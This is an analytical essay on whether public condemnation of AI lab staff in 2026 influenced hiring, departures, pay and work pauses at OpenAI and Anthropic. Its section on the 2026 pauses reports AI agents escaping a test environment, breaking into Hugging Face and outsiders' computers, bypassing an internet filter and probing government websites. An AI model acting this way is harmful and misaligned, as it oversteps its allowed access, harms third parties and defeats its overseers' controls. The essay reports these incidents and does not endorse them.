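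More than 100 million people saw the posts within days. According to Lichtenberg, Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, with a very similar complaint, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had made people more receptive. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was right, and only weak evidence that the public accepted his judgement of the companies.

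Hostile reactions came quickly too. The journalist Taylor Lorenz called his posts "sanctimonious doomer posting", and Gizmodo named him an "AI doomlord". Lambert writes that several factions tried to discredit him using details of his account and personal life. Coxon told TIME that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", given what the companies' own chief executives had said. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei had both signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

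None of this appears to have quietened him, but he had already resigned and had less to lose than the people who still worked there. He had also become famous, which can make up for a good deal of ridicule.

### Staff who agreed and stayed

Several Anthropic employees supported Coxon within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who had called xAI's release of Grok 4 reckless, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. A few hours before Coxon posted, OpenAI research vice-president Aidan Clark had publicly asked whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

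Zeteo listed eight people besides Coxon who raised the alarm that week. Six of them still worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The site asked what had taken them so long. Lambert thinks a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share Coxon's views, though he isn't sure they are a majority.

These employees agreed with Coxon about the danger, but did not necessarily accept his label. Hubinger said in the same post that Anthropic was trying its best. An employee who believes that AI may kill everyone, and that a worse company would otherwise build it, can share the critics' fear without feeling ashamed. Coxon said that many colleagues had agreed with him before he left, but stayed out of a kind of fatalism. They had accepted that the race would happen and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

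In July, a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* had already shown how many staff were uneasy. It asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatories at frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, while The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* gives roughly 1,400, probably because people kept signing. The letter accused nobody and required nothing of its signatories in their own jobs, so executives and their critics could both sign it. In Granovetter's terms, 1,400 signatures may lower the threshold for speaking, but an engineer who would refuse a task only after seeing colleagues do so has still seen no refusals.

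After Coxon's resignation, the non-profit Palisade Research published video testimonies by current and former staff of the leading companies. The staff said that their fears were not marketing and that the companies value employees who build new models more than those who urge caution, according to *Les chercheurs en IA mettent en garde les entreprises qui se précipitent*, a French edition of a Reuters story by Seetharaman. If they are right, the label "reckless" has little effect on promotions, because the companies esteem employees for the same conduct that outsiders condemn.

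The testimonies come from a narrow group. SMARTmania reports that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, that safety staff were over-represented, and that Palisade had published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. People passed over by a company may also have a grievance. Some speakers acknowledged such problems, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

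Two of them disagreed in substance with the fatalism that Coxon described. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced it. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks that companies exaggerate how much they need one another's agreement to stop, and that any of them could stop on its own. If Irving is right, a company cannot excuse itself by pointing to its rivals, which makes Coxon's accusation much stronger.

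### Hiring, departures and pay

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, claims in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that public criticism works partly through its effect on recruitment. He says companies are scared their staff will conclude "they're the bad guys", which would make talented people harder to hire and keep. This is plausible, but he gives no figures, and he is trying to recruit more critics.

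The best public data on careers suggest that a good reputation helps a company recruit and keep staff. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks employment, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were also eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic's reputation for caution may have attracted them, but its products or the rising value of its shares may have done so too. Whatever their reasons, the engineers who moved were still working at a frontier company.

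Pay is harder to interpret as a sign of stigma. In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber found that jobs people consider immoral tend to pay more. In their laboratory experiment, the participants who minded immoral acts least were the most likely to end up doing them. Opponents of Geoffrey Miller's plea for ostracism fear this kind of adverse selection. AI companies pay a great deal. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

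High pay could reflect either stigma, which reduces the supply of willing workers, or a surge in demand for them. Hiring numbers help distinguish the two. If stigma were the main influence, pay would rise while hiring stalled, but OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in late 2023 to several thousand in 2025. Demand for researchers evidently outweighed any reluctance, though AI companies might have grown faster without it. No company has published the number of candidates who turned down a job on moral grounds.

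There are more accounts of departures, and outside condemnation is seldom the reason given. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarises the reasons that eight people gave New York Magazine for leaving OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better elsewhere. They had known about the risks when they joined, but had since lost trust in the people in charge.

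Careful people can still be the first to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said in August of that year that its AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reported in October that three dismissed researchers thought their treatment could discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with independent experts. Their account is one side of an employment dispute, but even a few dismissals can influence a company's staff more than outside critics do.

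### What caused the pauses of 2026

The order of events suggests that the label did not cause OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had gained access to outsiders' computers. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that both companies then paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. Coxon did not resign until September.

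A larger pause did come after his resignation, when OpenAI stopped training and some other uses of its most capable models in late September. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had got past an internet filter five days earlier (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Either explanation could account for the pause without anyone at OpenAI having felt ashamed.

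The companies suspended work in which agents might get loose and tied its resumption to better safeguards, much as companies do after any serious security failure. If they had been responding to Coxon, one would expect them to give up the practice he condemned, which was using AI to speed up the building of more powerful AI.

They also had legal reasons. Breaking into other people's computers can lead to lawsuits and criminal investigations, even if a program did it without instructions. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that hides a known danger from investors can be liable for their losses. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn prospective shareholders of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. A company might now mention extinction in writing to protect itself in court, though researchers had once avoided the subject for the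 sake of their careers.

Political pressure grew at the same time. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to pause AI development. Executives who expected new laws had a reason to show restraint first. On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman agreed. Coxon's posts may have influenced the timing, since *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days between. But more than a thousand of the companies' employees had asked for something similar in July.

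Condemnation could still have contributed in ways these dates don't show. Staff worried about their company's reputation may report an incident sooner or argue for a longer pause. Records of internal discussions might show this, but outsiders don't have them.

The pauses were too short to keep new models off the market. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. Anthropic was selling its shares to the public that day, and protesters planned to gather at the company. Coxon had pledged to donate his equity, presumably from his years at OpenAI.
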